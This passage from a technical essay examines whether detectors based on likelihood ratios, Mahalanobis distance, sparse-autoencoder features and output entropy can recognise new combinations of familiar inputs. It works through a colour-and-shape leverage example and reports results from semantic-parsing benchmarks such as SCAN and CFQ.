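A model of the familiar data gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between unfamiliar and familiar data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one centred on 0 for familiar numbers and one centred on 2 for unfamiliar ones. A perfect model of the familiar numbers detects the unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 86%. A very bad model, centred far below zero, reaches 92% because it assigns lower probability to larger numbers.

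The likelihood ratio tested on Llama 2 includes both terms and uses the pretrained model as a stand-in for unfamiliar text. Its good results are therefore compatible with this argument. They show that a detector can work when someone can guess well what the unfamiliar data will be like.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about the unfamiliar data. Without such assumptions, the unfamiliar data could consist entirely of inputs that the detector accepts. The proof doesn't rule out a detector designed for new combinations of familiar parts, because these are a much narrower class than unfamiliar data in general.

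Not every missed change of source is a problem. Li and colleagues trained BART on Multi-NLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then set a threshold on the model's uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of new examples from that dataset. The same threshold accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI, a similar dataset, so the scores were no better than random ones at telling the two apart. But SNLI uses the same three labels for the same kind of question, so the model may still answer correctly. Li and colleagues stress that many applications need a model to handle mild changes, not flag them.

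*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that output scores often do work on images because the scores fall when familiar features are absent, not because the network detects anything new. An image of an unknown kind of object tends to activate fewer features strongly, so its feature vector has a smaller norm. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) confirmed one prediction of this hypothesis, that slight changes to an image easily raise its highest score, which can make an unknown object look familiar.

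If the hypothesis also holds for language models, new combinations of familiar tokens would be hard to detect. "The baby liked the hedgehog" contains a familiar noun in a familiar position, so the features for both should be active as usual. A feature could be missing only if the network also had features for particular combinations, such as "hedgehog as object". A similar problem occurs with images when a network confuses a new category, with high confidence, with a known one that it closely resembles. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

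### How far away a missing pair lies

Mahalanobis distance accounts for the relations between features, so it might still detect familiar features in an unusual arrangement. A small example shows how much this helps when a network represents a combination as the sum of its parts.

Suppose every input has a colour and a shape, with *n* possible values each, and training contains every pair except one. The code for a colour is a list of *n* numbers, 1 for that colour and 0 for the others, with 1/*n* subtracted from every entry so that the entries average zero. Shapes work the same way, and the hidden state *h* is the two codes side by side. With two colours and two shapes, *h* for a red circle might be (½, −½, ½, −½). The squared norm of *h* is 2(1 − 1/*n*) for every pair, so the norm cannot be used to detect the missing one.

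The squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

where μ is the average training state and Σ describes the training states' spread, restricted to the directions in which they vary. With *n* = 2, the four possible states form the corners of a square. Training covers three corners, and the missing pair is the fourth, which lies farthest from their average.

For larger *n*, the distance follows from leverage, a quantity from linear regression that measures how strongly a data point determines its own fitted value. The leverages of all data points add up to the number of parameters in the model. An additive model of colours and shapes has 2*n* − 1 parameters, and in the complete table of *n*² pairs every pair has the same leverage:

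$$\ell = \frac{2n-1}{n^2}$$

If we remove one pair, its leverage relative to the remaining *N* = *n*² − 1 pairs is ℓ/(1 − ℓ). This also equals (1 + *D*²)/*N*, so

$$D^2 = N\,\frac{\ell}{1-\ell}-1 = \frac{2n^2}{n-1}$$

The average squared distance of the training pairs is the number of directions in which they vary, 2(*n* − 1).

| Values per feature | Training pairs | Average *D*² of training pairs | *D*² of the missing pair |
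|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 99 | 18 | 22.2 |
| 100 | 9,999 | 198 | 202.0 |

The squared distance of the missing pair is four times the average when each feature has two values, but only 2% above the average when each has 100. The pair still stands out in this idealised case because the training pairs all have nearly the same squared distance (between 17.8 and 18.8 with 10 values per feature).

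Real hidden states carry much more information. Suppose the state has 768 dimensions, colours and shapes with 100 values each take up 198 of them, and the other 570 follow independent normal distributions. The squared distance then has a standard deviation of about 34 across inputs, so a difference of 4 gives an AUROC of about 53%.

Li and colleagues found that irrelevant directions cause similar problems in image networks. When they used examples of the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

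Rare words affect this distance far more than a missing pair does. In this kind of code, a value that occurs in a share *f* of the training examples contributes 1/*f* − 1 to the squared distance, so a word that occurs in one example in a thousand contributes 999. Any comparison that doesn't match word frequency would mostly measure rarity. Korun found no clear difference in this distance using whitened GPT-2 states, even though his novel prompts contained rarer words.

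A code that isn't additive could behave quite differently. For example, a code could represent two features as −1 or 1 each and add their product as a third number. All four states still have the same norm. The three numbers add up to −1 for the training pairs (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), but to 3 for the missing pair (1, 1). If each number has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the missing pair has a squared distance of about 533, compared with a training average of 3. Whether this detector can recognise a new combination therefore depends on how the network represents pairs, and the answer may differ between layers of the same model.

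### More active features on shuffled text

One way to look for traces of combinations is to reorder a text's words. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia-160M reordered text and examined its hidden states with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and often find that a feature is active mainly on inputs that share a theme.

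Suresh and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on states from ordinary web text. They then cut other texts into pieces of 1, 2, 6, 10 or 30 words, shuffled the pieces, and counted the active features. Shuffling smaller pieces activated more features. Shuffling single words raised the average number of active features by 81 in layer 9, where the effect was largest. They found a similar increase in an image network when they shuffled small patches of pictures.

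They interpret this to mean that a transformer draws on more concepts as its input becomes less structured, and so imposes meaning where there is none. A simpler explanation is that the autoencoder learned to describe the states of ordinary text with few features, and may need more to describe states unlike those, whatever the transformer does with its input. In both cases the number of active features would measure unfamiliarity, but it would increase with unfamiliarity, where the familiarity hypothesis might lead one to expect a decrease. The two findings are compatible, since the hypothesis concerns how strongly an image classifier's own features respond, and this experiment counts every feature above zero.

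Shuffling has an advantage over Korun's comparison because it leaves the words and the length unchanged. But it destroys grammar as well as creating new combinations. A 300-word text has 299 pairs of adjacent words. Shuffling single words breaks up nearly all of them, while shuffling 30-word pieces breaks up at most nine. "Brown cat" is a single new combination in a well-formed sentence, and its meaning follows from its parts. We therefore can't infer from an increase of 81 features on scrambled text that such a phrase activates any extra features.

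Suresh and colleagues also tested whether active features can predict errors, this time in unshuffled text. Gemma 2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, summarised 1,006 articles, and another model rated how far each summary departed from its article. A linear model based on the features that were active while Gemma processed each article explained 27% of the variation in these ratings. It correctly classified ratings as above or below the median 73% of the time. This is evidence that hidden states can help predict errors before the model writes anything. However, some of the features may simply indicate subjects or formats that are hard to summarise.

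*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) presents EigenTrack, another detector that uses hidden states. It measures how the variation in a model's activations is spread over different directions, compares this with the pattern expected of random noise, and tracks the result over time with a small classifier. It is meant to detect both invented answers and unfamiliar input. It may work better on disordered activations than on the question about Ana's teacher, where a network can represent the correct bridge entity in an ordinary-looking hidden state and still answer wrongly.

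### Commands that parsers had never seen combined

*Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing* (Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer, 2021) tested detectors directly on withheld combinations. The researchers trained small transformers and GRU networks, which are similar to LSTMs, on SCAN and CFQ. They took the new combinations from the benchmarks' test sets and, for comparison, held back a random 10% of the training examples as an ordinary test set.

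The simplest score was the entropy of the output probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the translation. The table gives the results for transformers. "False alarms" is the share of ordinary inputs the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the new combinations.

| What training lacked | Accuracy on new combinations | AUROC | False alarms | False alarms with five networks |
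|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" within longer commands | 0.4% | 99.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| "Turn left" within longer commands | 90.0% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
| SCAN, maximum compound divergence | 1.7% | 88.1% | 43.5% | 7.2% |
| CFQ, maximum compound divergence | 17.0% | 92.9% | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| Long action sequences | 0.0% | 79.8% | 61.5% | 22.8% |

These results are better than one would expect from the topic experiments alone. In most of these tests, a parser was clearly less certain about new combinations of familiar tokens. The detector in the last column averages the output probabilities of five separately trained transformers before calculating the entropy, which greatly reduces false alarms. A group of three transformers and three GRU networks did even better overall, with at most 6.2% false alarms on any row.

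The near-perfect result for "jump" is partly due to the training data, where the word occurred only as a complete command, so the network had seen it in only one position. When Lukovnikov and colleagues added training examples with "jump" in other positions, false alarms rose from 1.4% to 4.6%. That is still low, but the entropy could be a reaction to the word itself, because the test commands all contain "jump" and the longer commands used for comparison do not. The last row is the most worrying, because a single transformer got every long sequence wrong, yet its entropy separated those commands from ordinary ones less well than in any other test.

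Averaging over several networks uses the same kind of disagreement that Zheng and Lapata used to choose sentences for ReaCT. Li and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty disappears with enough data, and in one of their image experiments a related method became less useful as the training set grew. The objection depends on what the extra data contain, because networks trained on more commands without "jump twice" may still disagree on how to translate it.

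Networks can also make similar predictions because they share a wrong assumption. In the example with colours and shapes, leverage determines how much an additive model's prediction for the missing pair varies between noisy training sets. The variance is 3 times that of the noise when *n* = 2, but only 0.02 times when *n* = 100. With *n* = 100, additive models would therefore make very similar predictions for the missing pair, even if the true rule for that pair were not additive.

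Lukovnikov and colleagues measured how well detectors recognise novelty. In four of the five rows, the new inputs are nearly the same ones the parser gets wrong. The exception is the "turn left" commands, 90% of which the parser translated correctly. Among 1,000 such commands, about 100 translations are wrong, so a detector that flags 900 of the commands must flag at least 800 correct translations. The group of five networks flagged far fewer ordinary commands, but if it is about as accurate as a single network, it would flag just as many correct translations of the new ones.

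The chained facts in Wang and colleagues' experiment would make this problem worse. Hugo's boss is Ben, and about 20 chains begin with "Hugo, boss". About seven of them occur in training. The network eventually learns to answer about 12 of the others, but never the one about Ben's birthplace. A perfect detector of new combinations would flag all of the roughly 13 chains missing from training, including the 12 or so that the network answers correctly.
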